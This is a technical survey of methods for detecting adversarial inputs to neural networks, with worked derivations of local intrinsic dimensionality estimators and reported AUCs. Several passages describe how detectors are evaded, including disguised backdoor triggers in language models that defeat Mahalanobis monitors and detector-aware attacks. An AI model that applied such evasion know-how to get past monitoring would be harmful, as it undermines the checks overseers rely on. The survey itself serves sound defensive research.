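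With two labels, $U$ is 0.5 if half the runs give scores of (1, 0) and half give (0, 1). If every run gives (0.6, 0.4), $U$ is zero, although no run is very confident. $U$ therefore measures disagreement between runs rather than low confidence. The assumption is that the thinned-out networks give similar scores where training data are plentiful and different scores elsewhere.

Feinman and colleagues fed both measures into a logistic regression. Their non-adversarial test images included noisy ones, so the detector had to distinguish adversarial changes from noise. Its AUC was 92.6% on MNIST and between 85% and 93% across several standard tasks. The dropout measure works only for networks trained with dropout, and according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack evaded it.

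### Same density, different surroundings

Density can be the same at two points whose surroundings have quite different shapes. For example, suppose one set of training points on a plane forms a long straight line with points a sixth of a unit apart, and another forms a large square grid with points half a unit apart. A new input then replaces one point in the middle of each set.

| | Input on the line | Input in the grid |
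|---|---|---|
| Training points within distance 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel density, with $\sigma = 0.846$ | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Training points within distance 2 | 24 | 48 |

Neither a count of neighbours within distance 1 nor a kernel density with this bandwidth can distinguish the two inputs. They differ only in how the count grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on the line and quadruples it in the grid, because the line extends in one dimension and the grid in two. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures this rate of growth. If the genuine inputs with some label lie along a line, an input whose neighbours spread out in every direction is suspicious, however many neighbours it has.

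### Mahalanobis distance

Density estimates like the one above also treat every direction alike, although activations may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A simple unified framework for detecting out-of-distribution samples and adversarial attacks*, accounted for this with the Mahalanobis distance. From the training data they computed the average activations $\mu_c$ for each label $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations typically vary in each direction around their label's average. The squared distance from an input to the nearest label is then:

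$$D^2(x) = \min_c \; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. An input one unit from the average along the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$, which is ordinary. An input one unit from the average along the second has a squared distance of $(1/0.2)^2 = 25$, which puts it five standard deviations out. The Euclidean distance is the same in both cases.

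Lee and colleagues computed the distance at several layers and combined the results with a logistic regression. The method assumes that each label's activations form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. This assumption fits poorly when the activations lie on a curved manifold, because a point in the hollow of the curve can be close to the average but far from any real data.

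The distance is also of little use if an attacker can make the activations look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on language models with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. The AUC reached 94% when the trigger was a fixed phrase. It was 55% when the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, and 66% when the model's training had also penalised visible differences in its activations. A backdoor differs from an adversarial input because someone has tampered with the model itself, but the same kind of disguise can work against activation-based detectors in both cases.

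### How class scores move under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise in a different way from the label-flip rate. They measured how the network's scores move, whether or not the label changes. Let $y$ be the label that the network gives to $x$, let $z$ be some other label, and let $\eta$ be random noise. The quantity is the average change in the gap between the two logits:

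$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\,(Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_y) - (Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y)\,\big]$$

The detector subtracts the average of this number over genuine inputs with label $y$, then divides by the standard deviation over those inputs. It flags the input if the result is unusually high for at least one $z$.

For example, suppose an attacker has altered an 8 so that the network classifies it as a 3. The logits are 10 for "3" and 9 for "8", but under noise they average 9.5 and 9.3, a shift of 0.8 in favour of "8". If the same shift for genuine 3s has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this input is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The detector can flag it even if noise never changes the predicted label, and can also suggest 8 as the correct label.

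The assumption is that noise disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen change more than it disrupts the real features of the picture, so the scores move back towards the correct label. An attacker who knows this can look for a change that survives noise.

### Sudden shifts between layers

Newer detectors more often track what happens between layers. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, propose that the effect of an attack jumps at a few layers rather than growing steadily through the network. They compared images with altered versions and measured how much the difference in activations grew from each layer to the next, across 12 combinations of dataset and network. Growth went beyond the normal range in an average of 3.6% of cases when images were cropped, flipped or given added noise, and in 87.5% when they were attacked. For attacks, the largest jump accounted for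 70% of the total growth.

An operator can't make this comparison, because the unaltered version of a suspect image isn't available. Yun and colleagues therefore use two substitutes, which they fit only on genuine images.

For the recovery score, they train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. On genuine images, the errors are of similar size across layers. Let $e_k$ be the squared error at layer $k$, $\bar{e}$ the average over $n$ layers, and $H$ the entropy of the errors after a softmax, which is highest when they are all equal:

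$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = (\log n - H)\,\log \bar{e}$$

The first factor is zero if all the errors are equal and approaches $\log n$ if one layer's error is much larger than the rest. The second factor increases with the average error.

The logit score covers the final step, from the last hidden layer to the logits. The detector applies a few slight transformations to the image. It has learned to choose ones that disturb the activations of genuine images but leave the output steady. It then divides the change in output by the change in activations. A high ratio suggests that the network's answer is unstable.

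The combined detector ranks each of its two scores against those of genuine images, converts each rank to a position on a normal distribution, and adds the squares of the two positions. Squaring makes an unusually low score count as much as an equally unusual high one.

To set the threshold, Yun and colleagues sort the scores of $n$ further genuine images and pick the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The average false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ if future genuine images come from the same source as these. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, the measured rate was 5.6%. Severe changes in the images could make the detector flag too many genuine ones, but recalibrating on similar images brought the rate back to about 5%. Calibrating on $n$ images cannot guarantee a rate below $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of one false alarm per million genuine images would require about a million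 images.

On CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached AUCs of 99.9% against the fast gradient method, 99.99% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and 96.0% against Square, which searches by trial and error without using gradients. BEYOND, an earlier detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself, reached 99.3% against Square, but it needs an additional network about 12 times the size of the classifier, while Yun and colleagues add components only 1.5 times the classifier's size. These attackers did not know about the detector. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, an attacker who did know fooled both the classifier and the detector on more than three quarters of images.

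### Tracing the flow of information

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records a network's activity on each input as a graph. Each node stands for a neuron, or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern, and the graph includes only nodes whose activity exceeds a threshold. An edge connects two nodes if one feeds into the other, and carries a value derived from the network's weights. A CIFAR-10 image produces a graph with about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges. A second network learns to separate the graphs of genuine inputs from those of adversarial ones. *NeuroTrace* assumes that an attack disturbs the flow of information throughout the network, so different attacks should leave similar traces.

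They trained and tested a separate detector for each of six attacks on CIFAR-10, and every AUC was above 99%. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detectors caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial images. Each test used only 200 genuine images, so a 1% rate means two false alarms. The attacks could also change each pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range and 15 times the limit that Yun and colleagues set for PGD, which probably made them easier to detect.

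Ben Hmida and colleagues tested whether the traces are similar by training a detector on attacks that use the network's gradients and testing it on attacks that don't, and vice versa. Accuracy ranged from 96.7% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the published percentages are consistent with a test on just 30 genuine and 30 adversarial images, where each image changes the accuracy by 1.7 points. Speed is another obstacle, as extracting a CIFAR-10 graph took 16 to 21 seconds in their measurements, although they also give an estimate of 15 to 25 milliseconds. For now, they recommend the method mainly for offline work such as audits and investigations.

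### Functional attribution

Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid examining activations because of the disguises described above. Instead, they test whether the network handles an input the same way it handles inputs the operator trusts. They change the network's weights slightly, about 2,000 times in a row, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted input and on the test input. For the test input, they use the label the network originally gave, since nobody knows the correct one.

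If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, a change that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other. With $\ell_x$ for the series of losses on $x$, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the trusted inputs, the basic score is the average correlation:

$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}(\ell_x, \ell_{z_i})$$

A low score means that, on average, the trusted inputs account poorly for the network's answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues reason that abnormal behaviour depends on combinations of weights that hardly matter for normal inputs. They confirmed this in a small network with a backdoor, but say that larger networks may differ.

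The basic score can judge inputs one at a time, but the reported results for adversarial inputs are only for a variant that needs all the test inputs at once. This variant also computes the correlations between test inputs, uses them to place every input on a map, and measures the distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 88.0% to 98.2%. Part of this performance may come from adversarial inputs clustering together, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest for this variant in general. Such clustering would not help detect a single adversarial input, a difficulty shared with the batch tests of 2017.

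The following table gives the AUC of these detectors on CIFAR-10 for four attacks.

| Attack | Recovery score | Logit score | NeuroTrace | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| AutoAttack (for NeuroTrace, one of its component attacks) | 99.99% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| Square | 85.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 88.8% |

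The table can't be used to rank the methods. NeuroTrace was trained on examples of each attack and tested on much larger input changes, while the recovery and logit scores were fitted without adversarial inputs. The networks also differed. The two scores from Yun and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the attack. The recovery score does better than the logit score against AutoAttack but much worse against Square.

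### Detectors without access to the network

All the recent methods described so far need access to the network's internals, which a company that licenses a model from a supplier may not have. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measures internal activity from outside, using the electricity a small processor consumes while running the network. The method assumes that an adversarial input activates unusual neurons and so changes the pattern of power use.

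For each label, the detector uses a template chosen from noise-filtered recordings of power use on genuine inputs. The correlations between the template and the other recordings show how much recordings of genuine inputs normally vary. The detector correlates each new input's recording with the template for the label the network gave it, then uses a t-test to check whether the result fits the normal range. It flags the input if the p-value is below $10^{-5}$.

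In tests on two processors with 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The reported recall of 99.984% implies that about 250,000 of the inputs were adversarial and about 68,000 were genuine. If the genuine inputs were independent, zero false alarms among them would show, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is below about 1 in 23,000. The p-value threshold implies a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 only if the correlations follow a normal distribution far into its tails, and the experiments' hundred or so recordings per label are too few to confirm that. Paul and Zuzak also note that ageing hardware or a fault can trigger an alert.

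### Replacing the network

A detector that relies on a network's internals may stop working when the operator installs a new network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, measured how much worse their detector performed after such a change and tried to adapt it to the new network. The detector takes activations from four stages of the network, compresses each set to 128 numbers, and computes how similar the four results are. A small graph network turns these similarities and the compressed activations into a score. For a new classifier, they keep the graph network and train only the compression and small corrections that make the new activations resemble the old ones. The old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one to supply the activations used as a reference.

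Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this on three datasets and three changes of network, always against detector-aware attackers. The old detector, reused without retraining, had an average AUC of 29.9%. This is worse than guessing, because it tended to give genuine inputs higher scores than adversarial ones. A detector trained from scratch on the new network reached 84.0%, and GraphRectify reached 87.7%. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch worked better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. With the threshold fixed at a score of 0.5, GraphRectify was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the detectors trained from scratch.

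## Local intrinsic dimensionality and how it is estimated

The inputs on the line and in the grid above differ in their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is how fast the number of neighbours grows with the radius. The exact definition starts from the volume of a ball.

### From the volume of a ball to LID

A ball of radius $r$ is everything within distance $r$ of a centre. Its volume in $m$ dimensions is proportional to $r^m$, so doubling the radius multiplies a length by 2, an area by 4 and an ordinary volume by 8. Anyone who knows the volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$ at two radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ can therefore work out the dimension:

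$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\text{so}\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

A collection of data points has no volume, so the computer scientist Michael Houle used probability instead. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, build on his definition. Fix an input $x$ and draw another data point at random. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that this point lies within distance $r$ of $x$, and let $F'(r)$ be the rate at which the probability rises as $r$ increases. Comparing the radius $r$ with a slightly larger one, $(1+\epsilon)r$, gives the LID of $x$ at radius $r$:

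$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

The two expressions agree because, for a tiny $\epsilon$, the probability grows by about $\epsilon r F'(r)$. The logarithm in the numerator is then about $\epsilon r F'(r)/F(r)$, and the one in the denominator is about $\epsilon$. $\mathrm{LID}(r)$ is therefore roughly the percentage by which the expected number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by 1%.

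If data are spread evenly along a line that extends a distance of 1 on either side of $x$, the share within distance $r$ is $F(r) = r$, so $F'(r) = 1$ and the LID is $r \times 1 / r = 1$. If data are spread evenly over a flat disc of radius 1 centred on $x$, the share is $\pi r^2/\pi = r^2$, so $F'(r) = 2r$ and the LID is $r \times 2r / r^2 = 2$. If only a tenth of the data lay on the disc and the rest were far away, $F$ and $F'$ would both shrink by a factor of ten and the LID would still be 2.

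The LID of $x$ is the limit of $\mathrm{LID}(r)$ as $r$ goes to zero. It need not be a whole number, and in practice the radius matters a great deal. If points are spread over a long strip one millimetre wide, the data within a tenth of a millimetre of a point in the middle fill a disc, and the LID is 2. Within a metre, they look like a line and the LID is close to 1. The limit is 2, but a sample whose neighbours are several centimetres apart would give an estimate close to 1.

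### The maximum likelihood estimator

Nobody knows $F$ for real images. What one can measure is the distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$, and these are enough for an estimate because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. The distances to the nearest neighbours are the smallest of a large number of distances. Under mild conditions, the extreme end of a distribution approaches one of a few standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Distances cannot fall below zero, and for them the shape is a power law. For distances $r$ below some small threshold $w$:

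$$\frac{F(r)}{F(w)} \approx \left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}}$$

Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, worked out this link with extreme value theory. It holds because $\mathrm{LID}(r)$ is defined as the slope of $\ln F$ plotted against $\ln r$. If that slope approaches a constant as $r$ approaches zero, $F$ must be close to a power of $r$ there, and the only unknown is the exponent.

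Maximum likelihood picks the exponent $m$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Under the power law, a distance below $w$ has probability density $(m/w)(r/w)^{m-1}$. Multiplying the densities of all $k$ distances and taking the logarithm gives, apart from terms without $m$,

$$k \ln m + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{w}$$

This is largest where its derivative, $k/m + \sum_i \ln(r_i/w)$, is zero. With the furthest neighbour's distance $r_k$ as the threshold, the estimate is:

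$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator. Levina and Bickel had derived essentially the same formula in 2004 in a different way, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reproduces their derivation. They assumed that the data are locally flat and evenly spread, so that neighbours appear at random as the radius grows, at a rate proportional to $r^{m-1}$.

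Here is the calculation for two inputs with four neighbours each.

| Neighbour distances | Logarithms of $r_i/r_k$ | Average | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.693, −0.357, −0.105, 0 | −0.289 | 3.5 |
| 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 1.0 | −0.105, −0.051, −0.020, 0 | −0.044 | 22.6 |

The estimate is high when a point's neighbours are all about equally far from it. This is expected in many dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change the estimate, because it depends only on the ratios between distances.

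### Neighbourhood size and random batches

The estimate fluctuates less with more neighbours. According to Amsaleg and colleagues, its standard deviation is about $\mathrm{LID}/\sqrt{k}$, which is 22% of the LID for 20 neighbours and 10% for 100. If the estimate is 10, their formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 18 with 20 neighbours and 8.4 to 12.4 with 100. Small neighbourhoods also push the estimate upwards. If the power law held exactly, the average estimate would be $k/(k-2)$ times the true value, which is 11% too high for 20 neighbours. It would be twice the true value for the four neighbours used in the table, so the table's two estimates are only illustrations.

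But using more neighbours means including points further from $x$, and the power law is only reliable close to $x$. The 2015 tests on artificial data give an idea of the resulting bias.

| Artificial data | True dimension | Average estimate, 1,000 points | Average estimate, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Swiss roll", a rolled-up flat sheet | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Curved surface in 72 dimensions | 12 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
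| Gaussian cloud | 20 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Evenly filled hypercube | 24 | 14.1 | 16.7 |

On the roll, a large neighbourhood includes extra points from the next layer of the sheet. In the hypercube, it extends past the edge of the data, so the number of points inside grows too slowly as the neighbourhood expands. More data shrinks the neighbourhood and usually helps, but in 20 dimensions or more the estimates were still far too low with 10,000 points. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) still lists high dimensionality as a weakness of nearest-neighbour estimators.

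Amsaleg and colleagues concluded that estimates stabilise at around 100 neighbours. Ma and colleagues used 20 for two of their three datasets and 30 for the other, and searched for them in random batches of 100 genuine images instead of the whole training set. This saves a great deal of computing, but the 20 nearest images make up 20% of a batch and only 0.04% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If the power law held over that whole range, the batch neighbours would be $500^{1/\mathrm{LID}}$ times as far away as those from the full training set. That is 22 times for a LID of 2 but only 1.4 times for a LID of 20, so batches distort neighbourhoods less when the LID is high.

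Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on samples this small, but argue that the trained detector more than compensates. This is plausible if adversarial inputs have a much higher LID than genuine ones. Suppose every genuine input had a true LID of 10 and every adversarial input a LID of 20. With 20 neighbours, a random adversarial input would get a higher estimate than a random genuine one about 98% of the time. If the adversarial inputs had a LID of 12, this would drop to about 71%. An estimator designed for small neighbourhoods might do better. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* presents one that also uses the distances between the neighbours themselves and remains stable with as few as 20 points.

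### Why adversarial inputs might have a higher LID

Ma and colleagues argue from geometry that adversarial inputs have higher estimated LID than genuine ones. Genuine data lie near surfaces with few dimensions. An attacker can change every number in the input, so the altered input probably ends up off its original surface but still close to it. Its neighbours then come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

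The claim that genuine data lie near low-dimensional surfaces has good support. Amsaleg and colleagues' 2015 estimates for MNIST digits averaged 6.3, though each digit consists of 784 numbers. Even a bias as large as the one in the hypercube test would leave the true figure far below 784. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (Furon, 2020) estimated the LID of the 2,048 features that a network computes from each CIFAR or ImageNet image, and often found values above 30. Estimates also vary widely between genuine inputs. For MNIST the standard deviation was 2.7, so some unaltered digits have a LID well above the average.

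It is less clear that attacks use all the dimensions. The fast gradient method changes nearly every pixel, but the saliency-map attack changes only about 4% of them. Some attacks move the input along the surface rather than away from it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) analyse both kinds in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* and relate their strength to the gap between the number of input dimensions and the intrinsic dimension of the data. There is some evidence that attacks on models that handle images and text together push inputs off the surface. Under assumptions about how unevenly these models' internal representations are spread, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *GeoDetect* that an attacked input lies further on average from a random genuine input than its unaltered version does. A greater distance does not in itself mean a higher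 LID, though, because the estimate depends only on ratios of distances.

Ma and colleagues also added random noise of the same size as the attacks. In the network's final layer, the LID of the noisy images was nearly the same as that of the unaltered ones, and only the attacked images had a clearly different LID. Noise changes every pixel too and should also move an image off its surface, so leaving the surface in pixel space can't fully explain the difference. What the network does with the change must matter as well. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for speech, with attacks and harmless noise of matched strength.

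The step about neighbours from several surfaces has a mathematical gap. Suppose two straight lines of data cross at right angles at $x$. Together they span a plane, but doubling the radius only doubles the number of neighbours, so the LID is 1. In general, the combined LID of several surfaces at a given radius is the average of their separate LIDs, weighted by the number of neighbours each contributes. Mixing surfaces therefore cannot raise the LID above that of the highest one. Small batches weaken this step further, because a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains only about ten of each kind of object, so even for a genuine image, roughly half or more of the 20 neighbours show a different kind.

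What does raise the LID is distance from the surfaces. Put the altered input at height $h$ above a flat $m$-dimensional surface with evenly spread data. The data points within distance $r$ of it are those within $\sqrt{r^2-h^2}$ of the spot directly below, so $F(r)$ is proportional to $(r^2-h^2)^{m/2}$, and the definition gives

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = m \cdot \frac{r^2}{r^2-h^2}, \qquad r > h$$

This is very large when $r$ is just above $h$ and falls towards $m$ as $r$ grows. For $r$ below $h$ there are no data, so $F(r)$ is zero and the limit at $r = 0$ does not exist. Ma and colleagues assign the altered input a theoretical LID equal to the dimension of the region it lies in, but an estimator that compares the input with genuine data instead measures how isolated it is at the scale of its neighbours.

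If an attacker moves the first input in the worked example straight off its surface by 0.1, a tenth of the distance to its fourth neighbour, the estimate rises only from 3.46 to 3.53. Moving it by 0.5 raises the estimate to 5.0, moving it by 1 raises it to 9.3, and moving it by 2 raises it to 25.9.

*GradID* (2025) describes a higher LID for adversarial inputs as a common hypothesis, but proposes that the gradients of adversarial inputs have a lower intrinsic dimension than those of natural inputs.

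### Higher dimensionality makes attacks easier

Other theoretical work starts from the LID of the genuine input. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) studies a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training point. The attacker picks a training point $z$ that is the $k$-th nearest to the input $x$ and has a different label, then moves $x$ straight towards $z$ until $z$ is the nearest training point to it.

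Under the power law, the nearest neighbour is about $k^{-1/\mathrm{LID}}$ times as far away as the $k$-th. For $k = 100$, this ratio is 10% if the LID is 2 and 91% if the LID is 50. When the LID is 50, all hundred neighbours are almost equally far away, and moving the point slightly is enough to change their order.

Amsaleg and colleagues proved that, in a large enough dataset, it is sufficient to move $x$ by a fraction $\delta$ of its distance to $z$, where $\delta$ is below one half and

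$$\delta \ge 1 - (2k)^{-2/\mathrm{LID}} + \epsilon$$

for an arbitrarily small margin $\epsilon$. After the move, the expected number of data points at least as close as $z$ is at most one. For $k = 100$, the required fraction is about 41% at a LID of 20, 19% at 50 and 5% at 200. The proof assumes that the LID varies continuously around $x$.

They tested this on a billion descriptions of small image patches, moving 10,000 inputs with $k = 100$. Only 22 needed a larger move than the formula gives. They also tested features that networks computed from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which have far fewer images. Many of those inputs needed a larger move than the formula gives, but the necessary move still shrank as the LID rose.

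Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, extended the analysis to searches for similar items, where an attacker may want to move an item up or down the ranking. To improve a point's rank from $k_x$ to $k_t$, they give the necessary fraction as $1-(k_t/k_x)^{1/\mathrm{LID}}$, and their theorem has any slightly larger move succeed for certain. Furon showed that this is too strong. The necessary fraction varies at random with the positions of the data points, and in the limit of a very large dataset it follows the distribution

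$$\Delta = 1 - B^{1/\mathrm{LID}}, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k_t,\, k_x-k_t)$$

By this formula, a move of exactly the stated size makes the second-nearest point the nearest only half the time, and the hundredth-nearest point the nearest 37% of the time. The distribution closely matched measurements on six large datasets. The move needed still gets smaller as the LID rises, so the main conclusion of Amsaleg and colleagues holds.

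These are theorems about nearest neighbours, and Amsaleg and colleagues only conjecture that the trend holds for neural networks. The theorems give little support to LID detectors, although they are sometimes cited for that purpose. They show that genuine inputs with a high LID are easier to attack, not that an attack raises the LID. If anything, this is a problem for a detector, because the genuine inputs most at risk would look suspicious even before an attack.

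### Bounds for an altered input, and very small changes

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, address the LID of the altered input directly. Let $x'$ be the altered version of $x$, let $s$ be the distance between them, and let $y$ be the distance from $x'$ to some other genuine input, with $s < y$. $F(r)$ is now the probability that a random data point lies within $r$ of $x'$. For large datasets and a small positive number $\eta$, they prove that

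$$\frac{\ln\big(F(y)/F(s)\big)}{\ln(y/s+\eta)} \;\le\; \mathrm{LID}(x') \;\le\; \frac{\ln\big(F(y)/F(s)\big)}{\ln(y/s-\eta)}$$

Apart from $\eta$, this is the formula for the dimension of a ball with radii $s$ and $y$. Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that the bounds rise with the size of the change, but this conclusion depends on the experiments because the algebra alone doesn't establish it. As $s$ grows, the denominators shrink, but $F(s)$ also grows, which reduces the numerators. If $F$ follows a power law with exponent 10, the numerator is $10\ln(y/s)$, and both bounds are close to 10 for any $s$.

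Weerasinghe and colleagues moved 50 MNIST digits and 50 CIFAR-10 images in the direction that most increased the training error. Both bounds and the estimated LID rose with the size of the move. But some moves were as large as two and a half times the distance from the original input to the reference image, and the researchers acknowledge that real attacks tend to be limited in size to avoid detection.

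The theorem gives no reason to expect a higher LID after very small changes. It assumes that the LID is continuous, so the LID of $x'$ approaches that of $x$ as the change shrinks to zero. It also requires genuine data arbitrarily close to $x'$, so it doesn't cover inputs that have left the data's surface. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that the bounds become numerically unstable near $s = 0$. They argue that an attack has to be reasonably large to affect the classifier, but neural networks are vulnerable because small changes are often enough to fool them.

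Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves the image a distance of 1.66. Two images whose values typically differ by 0.2 are about 11 apart. If the whole shift points away from a flat surface and the neighbours are about 11 away, the formula for an input above such a surface gives a rise in LID of about 2%. This is much smaller than the 22% standard deviation of an estimate from 20 neighbours. Reducing the standard deviation to 2% would take about 2,500 neighbours.

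A tiny change in pixels can grow as it passes through the network, and LID detectors probably get most of their power from this growth. Ma and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images became distinguishable only in the later layers. If the wrong label narrowly wins, the input may lie between the groups of genuine inputs in those layers, far from all its neighbours. A stronger attack could move it in among genuine inputs of the wrong class, where its surroundings look normal. The results in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) mostly fit this explanation. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how decisively the wrong label should win. When Lu, Chen and Yu raised it from 0 to 20, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% to 83%, even though they retrained the detector for each value. The elastic-net attack fits less well, since in one version the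 AUC rose from 82% to 92% before falling to 83%.

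## The local intrinsic dimensionality detector and its test results

Ma and colleagues estimate an input's LID at every layer of the network and train a logistic regression to combine the estimates into one score. Their detector did well in its first tests in 2018, but did much worse when other researchers changed the attack settings.

### Training the detector

Training requires a finished classifier, a collection of genuine images and an attack to learn from. It takes seven steps:

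1. Take a batch of 100 genuine images.
2. Attack every image in the batch, which gives 100 adversarial images.
3. Make a noisy copy of every genuine image, with random noise of the same overall size as the attack's change to that image.
4. Run all 300 images through the classifier and record the activations at each layer.
5. For each image and layer, find the $k$ nearest genuine images in the batch, using the Euclidean distance between activations, and compute the LID estimate from those distances.
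6. Store the estimates, marked as positive for adversarial images and negative for genuine and noisy ones.
7. Repeat for the remaining batches, then fit the logistic regression to everything stored.

Including the noisy copies trains the detector to ignore random noise, which a network should tolerate. Without them, the detector might flag any image with slightly altered pixels.

Ma and colleagues count every operation as a layer, including pooling, dropout and ReLU. Their CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers by this count, so 26 LID estimates represent each image. With a weight $w_l$ for each layer and a constant $b$, the score is

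$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \sum_{l} w_l\, \widehat{\mathrm{LID}}_l(x)\right)}}$$

Training therefore fits only 27 numbers. To judge a new input, the operator compares it with a batch of genuine training images. The score depends partly on which images are in that batch.

In the published algorithm, the comparison batch includes the unaltered original of each attacked image during both training and testing. An operator who receives a suspicious image does not have its original, so the tests don't quite match real use. How much this matters depends on the implementation.

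### Five attacks on three datasets

Ma and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of about 99,000 small photographs of digits from house numbers. Their classifiers labelled 99.3%, 84.6% and 92.2% of the test images correctly, respectively. They discarded the misclassified images, trained the detector on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. For CIFAR-10, this left about 1,700 genuine test images, each with a noisy and an adversarial version.

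They trained a separate detector for each attack. The table gives the AUC of each detector and the average size of the attack's change on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | $L_2$ change on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% | 2.74 |
| BIM-a (stops when the label flips) | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% | 0.48 |
| BIM-b (fixed number of steps) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 3.39 |
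| Saliency-map attack | 92.2% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 3.64 |
| Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 0.37 |

On CIFAR-10, the optimisation attack makes the smallest changes but is among the easiest to detect. The fast gradient method makes changes seven times as large, and the detector does much worse against it. The size of the change in pixel space therefore poorly predicts whether this detector will catch an adversarial image.

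The differences in LID were clearest in the softmax output. This may help explain the result for the optimisation attack, which by default stops when the wrong label only just has the highest score and so leaves unusual confidence scores. But BIM-a also stops as soon as the label changes, and the detector's AUC against it is only 82.5%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Ma and colleagues compared their LID detector with the kernel density and dropout measures of Feinman and colleagues, training all of them on the same images. LID had the higher AUC for all 15 combinations of attack and dataset. Its margin over the two older measures combined was 14.5 AUC points for the fast gradient method on MNIST but only 0.2 for BIM-b on SVHN. Increasing the batch size to 1,000 images improved the best results.

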